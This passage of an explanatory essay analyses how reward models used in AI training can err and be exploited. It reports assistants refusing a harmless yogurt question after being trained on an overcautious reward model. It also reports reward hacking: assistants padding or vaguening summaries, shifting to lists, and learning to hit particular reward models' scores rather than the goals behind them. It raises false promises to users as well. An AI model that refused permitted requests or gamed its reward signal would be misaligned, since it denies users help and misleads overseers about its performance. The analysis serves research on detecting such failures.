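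The same formula shows that no average error, however small, guarantees a good result. Suppose false promises score $x$ instead of 5 and become rarer as $x$ grows, making up a share $e^{-x/2\beta}$ of the starting model's replies. The average error is then $(x+1)\,e^{-x/2\beta}$, which shrinks towards zero as $x$ increases. But the odds that the trained assistant makes a false promise are at least $e^{x/2\beta}$ to 1, so they grow without limit. A reward model can therefore be almost perfect on average and still produce an assistant that nearly always makes false promises. This is a worst case, since real training may never sample a reply that rare, and a real network may never give one such an extreme score.

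A limit on a reward model's *largest* error also limits how bad its top-scored reply can be. If every score is within $\delta$ of the truth, that reply is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best one available, however many replies the developers generate. In the worst case, the model overscores the top-scored reply by $\delta$ and underscores the best one by $\delta$. A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* makes the same point informally, saying that a reward model can be a little off but has to be approximately right everywhere. Held-out accuracy is an average, so it can't establish a limit on the largest error.

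Another contribution to the dialogue proposes having people rate ready-made descriptions of outcomes, so that the AI in training has no chance to mislead them. But it notes that an AI trained on the resulting reward model would learn to exploit the model in the same way that it would have exploited the raters. A reward model of welfare trained on written scenarios, like those in ETHICS, would have the same weakness.

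### A refusal to discuss yogurt

Lee, Cho and Park give a small example in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026). They trained assistants to balance goals such as harmlessness and helpfulness according to weights in the prompt, with a separate reward model scoring each goal. When the prompt gave most of the weight to harmlessness, the assistants refused to answer questions that carried no risk, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt.

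The harmlessness model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second harmlessness model, which was not used in training, penalised them. The problem affected every training method compared on that dataset, but didn't arise on another dataset, where the prompts really were harmful and refusing was the right response.

The first model was wrong to score the refusal higher, because an accurate answer about yogurt is just as harmless. The most likely explanation is that refusals mostly won in the comparisons the model learned from, because they mostly followed dangerous requests, and it learned to reward refusing whatever the request. This habit would then have improved its accuracy on held-out comparisons of the same kind too. Optimisation exposed the habit by producing refusals to harmless requests, where raters would hardly ever have seen them.

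People could tell which of the two models was wrong because they know yogurt is safe to talk about. If two models differed on whether to flatter the novelist, developers might not know which was right.

The Pell Grant example showed that pooling can harm a minority. Lee and colleagues show that this can happen even when the scores are correct, if developers look only at the average. A change that makes an assistant 1 point better for 90% of users and 1 point worse for the 10% it already served worst raises the average by 0.8 points.

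### When a second model helps

Suppose two reward models each overscore 1% of replies, and developers rank 100 replies by the lower of the two scores. A bad reply then ranks highly only if both models overscore it.

| Errors that the models share | Chance that both overscore at least one of 100 replies |
|---|---|
| Only those that coincide by luck | 1% |
| Half | About 40% |
| All | 63% |

A second model removes nearly all of the danger if its errors are unrelated to the first model's, but none of it if its errors are the same. Held-out accuracy can't distinguish the two cases, since every model in the table is equally accurate.

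Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with ensembles, groups of models whose scores developers combine. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data. They started with five versions of a language model, which differed only in the random numbers used in initial training on general text, and trained each version five times on the task, again changing only the random numbers.

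The 25 models had almost the same held-out accuracy. The largest models that judged summaries averaged 71.4% and typically differed from that average by less than one percentage point. But when two models from different versions each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time. Each model also rated its own picks more highly than the other models did, and reinforcement learning made the models disagree more.

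Combining five reward models improved the choice of summaries, especially when the models came from different versions. The researchers generated 64 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. A larger reward model, used as judge, preferred that summary to the starting model's 85.3% of the time when one model chose it, 87.3% when five models from one version did, and 90% when five models from different versions did. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the researchers had to make the models' scores comparable before combining them.

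Ensembles of reward models failed when all the members had the same weakness. The share of the assistant's answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the training data to about half after reinforcement learning with an ensemble. Summaries roughly doubled in length when the ensemble scored overall quality. When it scored factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contain a false claim. The members all scored these changes as improvements, so combining their scores did not reveal the problem.

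The choice of judge mattered for the same reason. A judge trained on the same data as the model it evaluates can miss the faults they share. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, they found more cases in which further optimisation made the answers worse.

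Three years later, Lee and colleagues showed how useful a more independent second model can be. One of the methods they compared trains an assistant to hit target scores on particular reward models. It did well in training by those models' scores, but fell far behind the methods based on reinforcement learning when different reward models scored the same answers. The assistant had apparently learned to score well on particular reward models more than to meet the goals behind the scores.

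This suggests that developers should train welfare reward models on different evidence as well as with different random seeds. Five models trained on the same 100 raters' verdicts about the cherry pie will probably all score it highly. A model trained on reports from allergic people the day after eating dessert would be more likely to give it a low score.

Developers could also test a reward model by using it to select replies and later asking the recipients how they are doing. For each of 400 writers, the model would select the highest-scoring of 100 replies. Another 400 writers would each receive a random reply from a set of 100. Six months later, researchers would ask all 800 how they were doing. With groups of this size, they would usually detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If the writers who received the top-scored replies were doing worse, the model would have failed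 to select better replies, which is what developers use it for, however accurate its scores were on held-out pairs. A careful panel should read the top-scored replies before they are sent, because it could catch problems such as a false promise of a film deal.
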